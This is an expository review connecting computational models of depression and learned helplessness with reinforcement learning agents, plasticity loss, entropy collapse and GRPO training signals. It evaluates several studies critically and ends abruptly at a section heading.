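In the model of control, believing in low control can reduce deliberate exploration and still make choices look more random. Suppose someone has tried a machine once and can now repeat it or try a new one, which has an expected payout of 4.5 points. If they consider the first payout a fairly reliable guide (a concentration parameter α of 1), a 9 raises the machine's expected payout to 6.75 and a 0 lowers it to 2.25. If they think payouts vary widely (α = 10), one payout hardly matters, and the figures are 4.91 and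 4.09. With a choice precision of 1 and no planning ahead, a person with α = 1 repeats the machine 90% of the time after a 9 and 10% of the time after a 0. With α = 10, they repeat it 60% and 40% of the time.

In this example, a trusting person with a low precision of 0.18 would also choose the same machine again 60% and 40% of the time. If a study fits only a simple learning model, a belief about control may therefore look like randomness.

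The choice of model seems to affect what studies find. In 2022 Pike and Robinson pooled 27 articles covering about 3,000 people with and without mood or anxiety disorders. On average, the published estimates of choice precision were slightly lower for patients, by about 0.2 standard deviations. But the studies had used different models, so Pike and Robinson simulated data from each study's model and fitted a common model to all of it. The difference in precision then largely disappeared, and patients learned faster from punishments and slightly more slowly from rewards. This fits the account of pessimism as unequal learning from good and bad surprises.

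Switching can also look erratic when a person thinks the world keeps changing. Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, tested 427 people online in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Participants looked for a target image that brought a reward 80% of the time, compared with 20% for other choices. The target changed without warning every 20 to 30 trials. Participants who had found the target still abandoned it after 34% of the misleading losses. Those who were more anxious or reported more uncontrollable stress did so more often. When the researchers considered stress and anxiety together, only anxiety predicted the switching.

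The model that best described these choices includes a belief about how often the target changes. Someone who was certain of the target before a single loss, and who knows that it changes on about 4% of trials, should think there is only a 14% chance that it has just moved. If they believe it changes on 30% of trials, that chance is 63%, so their switching follows from the belief and is not random.

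Depression scores predicted neither this switching nor worse learning. When participants were told of each change of target, stress and anxiety made no difference to learning. The study thus supports a link between anxiety and expecting change, but not a general learning problem in depression. Because the study was correlational, it cannot show that uncontrollable stress caused the switching.

### Beliefs about control and apathy

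Experiments in the 1970s tried to make people temporarily helpless. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed participants to noise they could not stop or gave them unsolvable problems. Both experiences later made participants worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams, which suggested that an expectation of failure carries over between quite different tasks.

Later results were less consistent. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* (Song and Vilares, 2021) reviews studies in which performance suffered on some tests but not others, or in which the effect did not carry over to a new situation. A 1978 revision of the theory attributed these differences to how people explain their failures. Someone who blames a particular puzzle should give up only on similar puzzles, while someone who blames a general lack of ability may give up more widely.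 The revised theory explains more of the human results but is difficult to test in animals. Song and Vilares also note that researchers had hardly studied whether the procedure causes anhedonia in people.

A larger study, *Exploring the Link Between a Prior Belief for Active Avoidance and Apathy* (Granwald, Triolo and colleagues, 2025), measured beliefs about control without trying to change them. It used the robber and factory tasks to estimate how likely 521 people thought it was, before any experience, that acting would prevent a bad outcome. About half of them had taken part in the earlier research on the two tasks, so the study is only partly independent of it.

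More optimistic people reported slightly less apathy about starting and finishing things. The correlation was 0.12, so optimism accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in apathy. Optimism had no detectable link to total depression scores or to any single symptom. In a network analysis, which measures the link between two quantities while holding the others constant, optimism was linked to apathy and apathy to depression, but optimism had no direct link to depression. The ability to enjoy things, which was not linked to optimism, had the strongest link to depression.

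These results suggest that pessimism about action and a loss of pleasure are separate problems. The study is not a good test of severe depression, because the participants reported no psychiatric diagnosis and most had few symptoms. Granwald and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. In their second group, a model with a separate belief for each task also fitted better than a model with one general belief, though a programming error had changed the task order for that group.

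Other experiments have tested whether depressed people correctly judge how much control they have. In 1979 Alloy and Abramson had students choose whether to press a button and then estimate how much control they had over a green light. Students with depressive symptoms were fairly accurate. Students without them overestimated their control, especially when the light came on often or earned them money. The idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately is called *depressive realism*. It is hard to reconcile with helplessness theory, which predicts that depressed people underestimate their control. It also affects how we should interpret inaction, because a person who correctly believes that acting will not help has a good reason not to act.

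The finding has not held up well. In 2022 Dev and colleagues repeated the button task with about 380 people in a preregistered study, which means they fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Depressive symptoms were not related to overestimates of control or to overconfidence in a separate task. The evidence therefore doesn't support the view that depressed people judge their control better than others do, or that they consistently underestimate it.

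### What recovery suggests

If passivity lasts because an animal never discovers that acting works, making it act should help. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs began to escape. Being forced to fight would likewise encourage the pessimist in the robber task, who initially estimates a 20% chance of success.

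*Behavioural activation*, a treatment for depression, uses a similar principle with the patient's agreement. The therapist helps the patient plan activities that are likely to be rewarding or useful, and the patient does them without waiting to feel motivated. Forcing someone to try things that usually fail would not help, because if the pessimist made four attempts at things that succeed only 20% of the time, its estimate would typically stay at 0.2.

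Behavioural activation works about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, a more complex treatment that also works directly on patients' beliefs. In 2016 Richards and colleagues reported a trial in which 440 adults with depression received one of the two therapies. A year later, both groups had improved about equally, although less highly trained staff had provided the behavioural activation. Patients can therefore recover without a therapist first correcting their pessimistic beliefs.

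The trial does not show why they recovered. Successful activities could raise a patient's estimate of control, but they could also increase the average reward in daily life, restore reward sensitivity or improve sleep. Some patients would have recovered without treatment, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, propose that teaching people to notice the effects of their actions could both treat and prevent depression. Animal research gives this some support, since adolescent rats that had been able to control shocks were still protected against inescapable ones 56 days later, but it remains a hypothesis for people. Researchers could test it by repeatedly measuring patients' beliefs about control and their reward sensitivity during treatment. If a change in beliefs causes recovery, it should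 come before symptoms improve.

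## Reinforcement learning agents given depression-like changes

Patients and helpless animals differ from healthy ones in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference makes them passive. In a simulation, researchers can change only one part of an agent. But they may build in the result, since an agent that loses points for every movement will move less. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore separates effects that follow directly from an altered reward from those that were not written into it, such as whether an agent recovers once the reward returns to normal.

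### Weakening a network's connections

Chalmers and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, impaired an agent by weakening the connections in its small artificial neural network, without changing its rewards. Such a network is a set of linked units whose connection strengths, or weights, change with training. The weakening imitated a loss of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths through which neurons connect. Depression tends to be accompanied by fewer of these spines in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex.

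The network controls an agent in a room. The agent sees a patch of five by five squares, and at each step it turns left, turns right or moves forward. A required goal always stands in the same place, gives a large reward and ends the episode. Optional goals appear at random places and give small rewards, and a hazard gives a punishment. Training normally adjusts the weights to make the squared prediction error δ² small. Chalmers and colleagues added a penalty for strong connections, so that training reduces this sum instead:

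δ² + ½ × λ × (sum of all squared weights)

The penalty, known as weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero and pulls strong weights hardest. Its strength, λ, was 0 in the healthy agent and 0.003 in the impaired agent.

The healthy agent collected almost two optional goals per episode and the impaired agent about one. The impaired agent still reached the required goal every time, and it settled on its simpler strategy sooner than the healthy agent settled on its own. When one extra action would have collected an optional goal on the way, the impaired agent valued going straight ahead more highly. Judging by its value estimates, it also discounted the future more heavily, although both agents trained with γ = 0.9.

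Another test moved each agent through four positions towards a hazard that lay in front of the goal it had to reach. The value the healthy agent assigned to moving forward rose until the last position, where going around the hazard became better. The value the impaired agent assigned to moving forward fell from the second position on, so its avoidance had spread to places where moving forward was still safe.

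Nobody wrote these changes into the reward. A simplified calculation suggests how one penalty could cause a selective loss of interest. Suppose a single weight w predicts the reward r of an object that is in view on a fraction p of steps. Training then settles at:

w = r × p / (p + λ/2)

With λ = 0.003, the agent keeps 99% of the object's value if the object is in view on 10% of steps, 87% if on 1%, and 40% if on 0.1%. Decay therefore removes most of the value of things the agent rarely sees. The required goal looks much the same in every episode, while an optional goal can appear in many positions, each of which is rare.

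The impairment is not general, since the impaired agent did slightly better than the healthy one in a room without hazards or optional goals. Programmers often use a little weight decay to improve learning, and it helped here too, up to a point. Chalmers and colleagues chose the decay level, λ = 0.003, somewhat arbitrarily after trying a range of values, so they selected a level that does harm but not the kind of harm it does.

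They interpret the result as a loss of capacity, in which a network with weaker connections can support survival but not hobbies. Their control experiment counts against this. When they deleted 10 to 30% of the connections at random, the agent showed neither the loss of interest nor the heavier discounting, and it had trouble reaching even the required goal. If lost capacity were enough to explain the result, deletion should have had similar effects.

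Deleting connections also looks more like spine loss than decaying them does. Chalmers and colleagues reply that a strong connection in the brain consists of many synapses, so random spine loss would weaken strong connections most. The simulation also weakened the whole network, whereas depression affects spines unevenly, and their density tends to rise in the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens.

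### Comparing decay with other explanations

Chalmers and colleagues also simulated four accounts of depression that concern the processing of rewards.

| Account | Change to the agent |
|---|---|
| Weaker dopamine signal | Prediction errors count a tenth as much |
| Heavier discounting | γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 |
| Faster learning from bad experiences | Punishments double and rewards halve |
| More exploration | Softmax choice replaces a fixed 5% of random actions |

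By their criteria, only weight decay produced both anhedonia and generalised avoidance. However, the comparison was biased towards weight decay, because they tried many strengths of it but only one setting of each alternative.

The rival account meant to represent pessimistic learning also differs from that theory. It doubles punishments and halves rewards, which changes how much outcomes are worth, whereas a pessimistic learner has unequal learning rates. The four accounts did not include low reward sensitivity or high effort cost, two of the main explanations of lost motivation.

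The evidence that decay increases exploration is weaker still. The healthy and impaired agents both took random actions 5% of the time. Chalmers and colleagues calculated how each agent would have chosen under a softmax rule, and measured how far the result differed from the healthy agent's. But decay also lowered the agent's values overall, which alone would make softmax choices more even.

*Simulating Depression with Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis by Dunsky (2026), compared explanations against a pattern found in patients. In an experiment by Vandendriessche and colleagues, 30 people with depression and 26 without it chose repeatedly between two symbols. Each choice won or lost one point. The two symbols won 60% and 90% of the time in a rich setting, and 10% and 40% of the time in a poor one. People without depression learned about equally well in both settings, while patients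 did worse in the poor one.

Dunsky simulated nine models, with 1,000 healthy and 1,000 depressed agents for each. The table shows the approximate share of correct choices after 50 trials for three of the models.

| Change in the depressed agents | Healthy, rich and poor | Depressed, rich and poor |
|---|---|---|
| Learn more from losses than from wins | 73% and 75% | 80% and 64% |
| Expect to lose at the start | 77% and 69% | 80% and 71% |
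| Wins count for less | 80% and 67% | 77% and 65% |

Dunsky concludes that unequal learning rates explain the pattern best. But making wins worth less gives the depressed agents nearly the same gap between settings. That model fails because its healthy agents also show a gap, while people without depression showed none. Its healthy agents learn equally from wins and losses, whereas those in the first row learn more from wins. The comparison therefore suggests that healthy people have an optimistic bias, but it does not rule out low reward sensitivity in patients. A fair test would combine optimistic healthy agents with depressed agents that are less sensitive to reward.

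This task can't distinguish two of the nine models. In one, the learning rate depends on whether the agent won or lost, and in the other, on whether the prediction error was positive or negative. Every reward is +1 or −1 and every estimate lies between those values, so the error is always positive after a win and negative after a loss. Dunsky also judged by eye how well the models fit.

### Effort costs and a reward that displaces the task

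Prasad altered the reward instead of the network. The agents move through small grids, and Prasad changed one setting at a time to imitate each of seven disorders. In the depression version, the agent loses points for every forward move but not for turning on the spot. The table shows the share of the agent's actions that were forward moves, averaged over ten training runs.

| Environment | No cost | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
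|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risky and a safe goal | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lava with one gap | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lava crossing | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agents move almost normally until the effort required reaches some level, and then they stop, although Prasad describes the response as graded. The theory of effort predicts this threshold when an agent can't choose its speed, because reaching the goal is either worth the effort or not.

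The position of the threshold is more interesting, because some agents seem to stop too early. Crossing a nine-by-nine grid from corner to corner takes about 12 forward moves. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, that loses 0.12 points, so the trip is worthwhile if reaching the goal earns one point. Agents in the lava crossing stopped anyway, which makes them inert. This early stopping was not built in, unlike the effort penalty. They likely stopped because an agent is penalized for its mistakes before it knows the way. If it makes 100 forward moves before it first finds the goal, it has already lost a full point, and it may learn to stay put before it learns where the goal is.

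Agents can also stay in place when effort isn't penalized. Under the usual training settings, the healthy agent in the grid with moving obstacles turned on the spot until time ran out. Prasad reports solving this problem by raising the learning rate and the bonus for varied choices, but in the final results healthy agents succeeded in that grid 30% of the time. Staying in place there is therefore poor evidence of a depression-like state.

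Another flaw in the analysis is that it would exclude the most severe cases of depression in the table. Prasad planned to analyse only agents that reached a goal in at least half of their episodes, to avoid mistaking incompetence for a symptom, but an agent that never moves forward cannot meet that threshold.

In the addiction model, one tile gives a small bonus for every step the agent spends there. At bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02, the agents almost ignored the tile. At 0.05 they spent half their time on it, and at 0.1 about three quarters, and they gave up the goal. The rewards explain this, because at 0.05, twenty steps on the tile add up to as much as a goal worth one point, and reaching the goal would end the episode and the bonuses with it. The tile works like the loose wire that adds points to an agent's counter, and the agent pursues it because its learning is intact.

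Prasad repeated both experiments in a three-dimensional world, using a different network that received only images. An effort penalty of 0.03 almost stopped forward movement, and agents with a tile that gave a misplaced bonus spent most of their time on it. The main text and the appendix agree on this overall pattern but disagree on the details, which are therefore less certain. The text reports five runs per condition and no loss of movement under addiction, while the appendix reports three runs, in which forward moves fell from 73% of actions to between 47% and 65%.

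### Which agents recover

Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, either keeping the altered setting or removing it. Agents with anxiety or post-traumatic stress also received *graded exposure*, in which the safe route carries a penalty that gradually falls to zero.

| State and its cause | Measure | Setting kept | Setting removed | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction: bonus tile | Time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 | Not tried |
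| Compulsive checking: bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking | 0.23 | 0.00 | Not tried |
| Mania: penalty when threats are out of view | Deaths | 0.53 | 0.00 | Not tried |
| Depression: effort cost | Forward moves | 0.00 | 0.20 | Not tried |
| Anxiety: penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the risky goal | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Post-traumatic stress: shock on the short route | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
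| Impulsivity: heavier discounting | Choice of the later, larger reward | 0.11 | 0.00 | Not tried |

Prediction errors explain much of this pattern. An addicted agent expects a bonus from the tile, so once the bonus is gone, each step there yields less than expected and the tile loses its value. An anxious agent that takes the safe route gets exactly what it expects, so its estimates don't change. The same is true of an agent that stands still, expecting and receiving nothing. Like the pessimist who never fights the robber, these last two agents don't get the experience that would correct their estimates.

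Prasad tried two ways of exposing anxious agents to a route they feared. Rewarding them for reaching it failed because they never went there to receive the reward. Penalizing the safe route worked, and the improvement lasted after the penalty had faded. The exposed agents then chose the risky goal more often than healthy agents, which chose it 73% of the time, so exposure may have trained a new preference instead of restoring the old one.

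After simple removal, the value was 0.20 for anxiety, post-traumatic stress and depression, but the results were spread differently. For anxiety and post-traumatic stress, the spread fits one agent in five recovering completely and the other four not at all. For depression, the five agents were nearly alike, each making forward moves on about a fifth of its steps, compared with about four fifths for healthy agents. A method that worked for avoidance might also help here, for instance a fading penalty on standing still. This would be the counterpart of dragging a helpless dog across the barrier, but Prasad did not test it.

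The agent with decayed connections recovered more fully. When Chalmers and colleagues removed the decay, the agent's performance dropped, then climbed back to its earlier level as the whole network reorganised. The agent had continued to cross the room in every episode to reach the required goal, so it kept coming near optional goals and could relearn their value. Chalmers and colleagues note that it would not have recovered in an empty room. Removing the cause of an impairment may therefore be enough only if the agent still encounters what it has lost interest in.

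### Forced moves as a cure for helplessness

Another approach is to put a healthy agent in a harsh environment to see whether it gives up. Shahid (2026) reports in *The Agency Circuit* that agents in a punishing zone fall into something like learned helplessness, and that occasional forced moves rescue them.

The environment is a 20-by-20 grid with a goal worth 10 points. The agent loses 0.01 points for each ordinary step and more for each step in a five-by-five zone in the middle. A standard agent almost never reached the goal, and neither did one with a curiosity bonus for events it could not predict. Both stayed in the zone for nearly the whole episode. Shahid's agent has an extra network that estimates how badly the next 20 steps will go. If this estimate of helplessness is high and the agent is in the zone, the program forces a random move. This agent usually reached the goal.

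The comparison is uneven, because Shahid's program has the zone's location and the other agents do not. The size of the penalty is also unclear, because Shahid gives it as 0.1 points in the text and 2 points in a figure. No agent trained on the same grid without the zone, so the standard agents might have failed simply because the goal was hard to find.

The stuck agents were probably not helpless. In the experiments on dogs, nothing the animal did could end the early shocks. In Shahid's zone every move works, and an agent in the centre can walk out in three steps. With a penalty of 0.1 points per step in the zone and γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth −10 and wandering outside forever is worth −1, so leaving is better even for an agent that never finds the goal. An agent that stays has learned the wrong values, but it did not learn them from actions that had no effect. The agents also could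 not choose to do nothing, and the stuck ones moved in loops.

Shahid explains the cure by saying that a forced move restores the agent's belief that its actions matter, but the agent has no belief about control that could influence its ordinary moves. After a forced move, a control value c jumps towards 1 and then shrinks by 0.5% per step. This value affects only when the next forced move may happen. The agent chooses its ordinary moves from values that do not depend on c.

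That leaves the extra random moves themselves. All the agents already explored at random, on every step at first and later on 10% of steps, or about 50 times in a 500-step episode. The program picks forced moves in the same way, from the same four directions. A ten-step pause after each forced move would allow one every 11 steps, about the rate of ordinary exploration. But the program also requires the estimate of helplessness, multiplied by 1 − c, to exceed 0.8. Because the estimate is at most 1, c must first fall below 0.2, which takes about 320 steps from a value near 1. An episode then has room for only one or two forced moves, and it is hard to see why these would help when 50 ordinary random moves do not.

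Forced moves could matter if Shahid switched off random exploration when measuring success. An agent that always takes the action it values most can circle between the same squares forever, and a single forced move might break the loop. The standard agents would then need only a little randomness, not an estimate of helplessness. A fair test would give the standard agents the same number of random moves inside the zone.

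Shahid also tested the trained agents on new zones without further learning. In one zone, every action sends the agent back to the start, so a forced move can't help. Shahid's agent still reached the goal on most attempts, so it must have taken a route that avoids the zone. It had probably learned better values during training, though the experiment does not show why.

### Adversity that produces helplessness but not apathy

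*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) simulates agents that face adversity early in life. The agents meet threats, prey and possible allies, and choose among actions such as fighting, fleeing and befriending. Some seek dominance and others seek to be useful to their group. Hu ran 200 simulations of each type with weak, moderate and severe threats. Under severe threats, learned helplessness made up an average of 15.2% of the behaviour of dominance-seeking agents. It did not occur under weaker threats or in the other type of agent, and apathy did not occur at all.

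Hu built both kinds of inaction into the model as options. An agent is helpless when it predicts that every action will end too badly, and apathetic when it predicts that no action will bring enough reward. For example, an agent that expects to lose 20 points by fighting and 15 by fleeing is helpless. Hu argues that the design favoured neither kind, but the three conditions differed only in how severe the threats were, and stronger threats push predictions towards large losses. Apathy would be more likely in a world with mild threats and nearly worthless prey, which Hu did not simulate.

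Hu also uses "helplessness" differently from its usual sense. A helpless dog fails to escape a shock it could now avoid, whereas Hu counts inaction while the severe threats are still present. If every action would end badly, doing nothing may be the best choice, and in that case the agent is not inert. To test for learned helplessness, Hu would have to move the agents to a safer world and see whether they remained passive.

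In 1,000 further runs with dominance-seeking agents under severe threats, 704 agents were helpless 20% of the time on average, and the other 296 almost never were. All the agents had the same design and faced the same range of threats, so the differences came from chance events, such as the order in which they met threats and allies. Dogs given inescapable shocks split in a similar way. Hu found that agents that befriended others more were much less helpless (a correlation of −0.91). This may not mean that friendship protects them, because both figures are shares of an agent's time, so more time spent on one leaves less for the other.

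## Networks that stop learning or exploring during ordinary training

Agents can also deteriorate when nobody tries to impair them. A network trained for a long time can become less able to learn, and an agent that succeeds early can get stuck repeating one way of acting. Either may look like a loss of motivation, even though the agent still receives its full reward and may still expect a lot of it.

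### How a network loses plasticity

Plasticity is how fast a network can still learn from further training. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) measures plasticity loss by comparing an old network with a new one that has random weights. If both train on the same new task and the old network ends with an average error of 0.3 and the new one with 0.1, the old network has a plasticity loss of 0.2, though it may still do its earlier task well.

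This problem probably starts with changing training targets. A network that learns to recognise cats trains on fixed labels, but an agent trains its value estimates towards r + γV(s′), and V(s′) comes from those same changing estimates. Changes in its policy also lead it to new states. As the agent improves, it collects more reward, so the targets tend to grow.

Agents usually learn values by reducing the squared error between the network's prediction and a target. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the weights, is then proportional to the error, so large targets can cause large adjustments. If the network predicts 1 and the target jumps to 100, the error is 99 and the gradient is 990 times as large as for an error of 0.1. Repeated large adjustments make the weights grow.

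Large adjustments during training can leave some units outputting zero for every input. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add a constant to the sum of their weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a unit with one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. If a large adjustment lowers the constant to −2, the result never exceeds −1, so the unit always outputs zero. Training adjusts the weight and constant according to how much a small change in each would affect the error. Here a small change in either has no effect, so however large the error becomes, the unit keeps outputting zero unless earlier layers change its input.

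A unit counts as dormant if its average output is a tiny fraction of its layer's average. As more units go dormant or respond alike, the network represents different situations in similar ways, which makes it harder to learn different values for them. Useful gradients also shrink, because units that output nothing pass no gradient back to earlier layers.

Klein and colleagues present this chain as a hypothesis because most of the evidence for it is correlational. Dormant units might cause plasticity loss or merely accompany it. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory in which less varied representations and weakening gradients cause plasticity loss, and it proposes a remedy for the weakening gradients.

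### Agents that stop improving

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, an agent designed for Atari video games, on a repeating cycle of games. It played each game for 20 million frames before moving on. It usually did well on its first visit to a game and worse on later ones, and in some games it eventually stopped improving.

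When an agent cycled through ten games, its weights changed only 20% as much during its tenth visit to Alien as during its first. For an agent that played only Alien, the figure was 75%. The cycling agent's errors had grown, so it still had plenty to learn, but fewer than 1% of the units in its later layers were active and its gradients had almost vanished. The agent also deteriorated when it cycled through variants of Breakout, but with variants of Freeway it recovered faster and did better on later visits.

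Plasticity loss most closely matches a learning rate α near zero in the models of depression, because in both cases even a large prediction error barely changes the agent. In their meta-analysis, Huys and colleagues linked depression and anhedonia more to low reward sensitivity than to slow learning, so plasticity loss is a poor model of anhedonia.

Networks trained without rewards also lose plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse.

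Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the task never changed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of its network's units were dormant. Its policy had collapsed, but the ant was probably moving badly rather than lying inert, because episodes end early if it jumps too high.

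*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) explains why such a collapse can be sudden after a slow decline. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy in the states the agent has just visited. This limit works only if the network represents states differently enough. Suppose a damaged network represents state B as three times state A. An update that raises an action's score by 0.2 in A raises it by 0.6 in B, where nothing limits the change. The representations deteriorate throughout training, but performance depends on them mainly near the collapse.

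### What resets restore

An early explanation of these failures was the *primacy bias*, a term from psychology for the lasting influence of first experiences. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent collect 100 data points and updated it 100,000 times on those alone. They then resumed normal training, but the agent had not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

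In another experiment, they updated an agent nine times per step, and it learned poorly. They then gave its recorded experiences to a new agent with the same design but new random weights, which soon performed almost optimally. The first agent had therefore collected enough data to perform well but could not learn from it.

The pessimist in the robber task can learn but never gets the relevant experience. Nikishin's agent already had enough experience but had trouble learning from it, so more would do little to help. The primacy bias therefore has little in common with learned helplessness beyond the lasting effect of early events.

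Nikishin and colleagues propose regularly resetting the last layers of the network to random weights, or all layers if the network is small, while keeping the recorded experiences. The agent gets worse after each reset and then relearns quickly. Resets raised the typical score by about 31% for one kind of agent on simulated movement tasks, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. For another kind of agent, on Atari games, they raised it by about 26%. Deleting the experiences as well was very harmful. Klein and colleagues report that researchers have since shifted their attention from early overfitting towards measurable causes such as dormant units and growing weights.

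Other remedies target those causes:

- Abbas and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a pair of outputs, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, so that one of the two is almost always active. The agent could then relearn each game as well as before, but it still forgot the game between visits.
- *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that they do not disturb what the network already does. This left far fewer dormant units and improved performance.
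- Dohare and colleagues continually reset the least-used units. In one image network, this meant replacing about one unit in its last layer every 200 updates. With this method and slight weight decay, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

Weight decay often preserves plasticity because it keeps weights small, but it also made the agent of Chalmers and colleagues lose interest in optional goals. In the ant experiment, weight decay alone reduced the damage but made the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

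Klein and colleagues find that general methods for stabilising networks often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity, but no method works on every task. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, greatly helps agents that control a simulated dog but harms agents on MetaWorld, a set of robot tasks. Nobody can yet predict which tasks will cause severe plasticity loss.

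One technique in the survey, *plasticity injection*, could help distinguish a network that cannot learn from one that expects nothing from acting. It freezes the old network's estimates and adds two identical new parts, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign:

Q = old estimate + new trainable part − frozen copy of the new part

Plasticity injection adds new parts to the network that cancel each other out at first, so the agent's expectations do not change, but it can learn again. If the agent then improves, plasticity loss was holding it back. An agent that stands still because it expects nothing would still expect nothing after the injection, and should need new experience, as Prasad's anxious agents did. Some agents could have both problems. But plasticity loss does not require low expectations, and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*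 (2026) treats value estimates that grow out of control as one possible cause of it.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that GPT-type language models lose plasticity even when the mix of training text stays the same. Larger models lose it later, but doubling a model's size less than doubles the delay.

### Early success and the loss of exploration

A network that can still learn may stop exploring. Verma describes the loop behind *entropy collapse*, in which training makes successful actions more likely, so the policy's choices become less varied and its entropy falls. The agent then samples fewer alternatives, so other actions have even fewer chances to succeed.

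Suppose a model has two ways of solving a problem and at first uses each half the time. One of them happens to succeed early, so training favours it. The table shows how likely the model is to make eight attempts without using the other method.

| Share of the favoured method | Policy entropy | Chance that eight attempts leave out the other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
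| 99% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits | 99% |

In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Low entropy is harmless if the favoured method is the best one, but if a neglected method is better, the model will rarely discover it.

Entropy collapse makes an agent repetitive, but the agent becomes inert only if the action it repeats is to do nothing. In the softmax model, the change looks like a rise in choice precision, whereas some studies report slightly lower precision in patients. Like the pessimistic agent, this agent stops collecting evidence about its alternatives, but it does so because of past success rather than an expectation of failure.

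Raising entropy too far causes the opposite problem. Verma describes high-entropy agents as exploring but incoherent, and a later version of the search agent had this problem. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes methods that control entropy throughout training, and reports that the resulting models remain easier to train on later tasks.

That result suggests a link between exploration and plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find that the spread of a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, find that language models trained for too long on example answers become overconfident in their choice of tokens, and reinforcement learning then improves them little. This may be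 partly because a model that always gives the same answer leaves no different answers to compare during training.

### When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds

This lack of contrast is easiest to see in GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, earning 1 point for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then scores 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58, so training makes responses like the correct ones more likely.

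If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average of 1, and the scores are again 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the strength of the update when k of G attempts succeed:

strength = √(k × (G − k)) / G

This is 0 for a unanimous group, 0.33 for one success in eight, and 0.5, its maximum, for an even split.

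*Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that all G attempts in a group succeed or all fail as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For groups of eight, these outcomes are most likely when the task is very hard or very easy.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups without a signal |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

Such losses occur in practice. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no learning signal at the worst point of training, which left the policy almost unable to change. According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the usual training charts can look stable while this happens.

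The model does not become helpless when all eight attempts in a group fail. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expected reward, so these failures produce no prediction errors and the model keeps trying in the same way as before.

A small effort penalty could change this. Suppose all eight attempts fail, seven of them are long and lose 0.1 points each for their length, and one is short and loses nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of these differences, so the short attempt scores 2.65 and each long one −0.38, exactly as if the short attempt had been the only correct one. Training would then favour shorter attempts on problems the model cannot solve, and the penalty might make the model inert.

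*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies. DAPO discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward and samples new ones. At a 2% success rate, it would need to sample about seven groups, or 54 attempts, to get one with mixed rewards, and it would never get one for a problem the model cannot solve. RL-ZVP instead uses token entropy to create a training signal when all the rewards are equal.

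### Reasoning that ignores the problem

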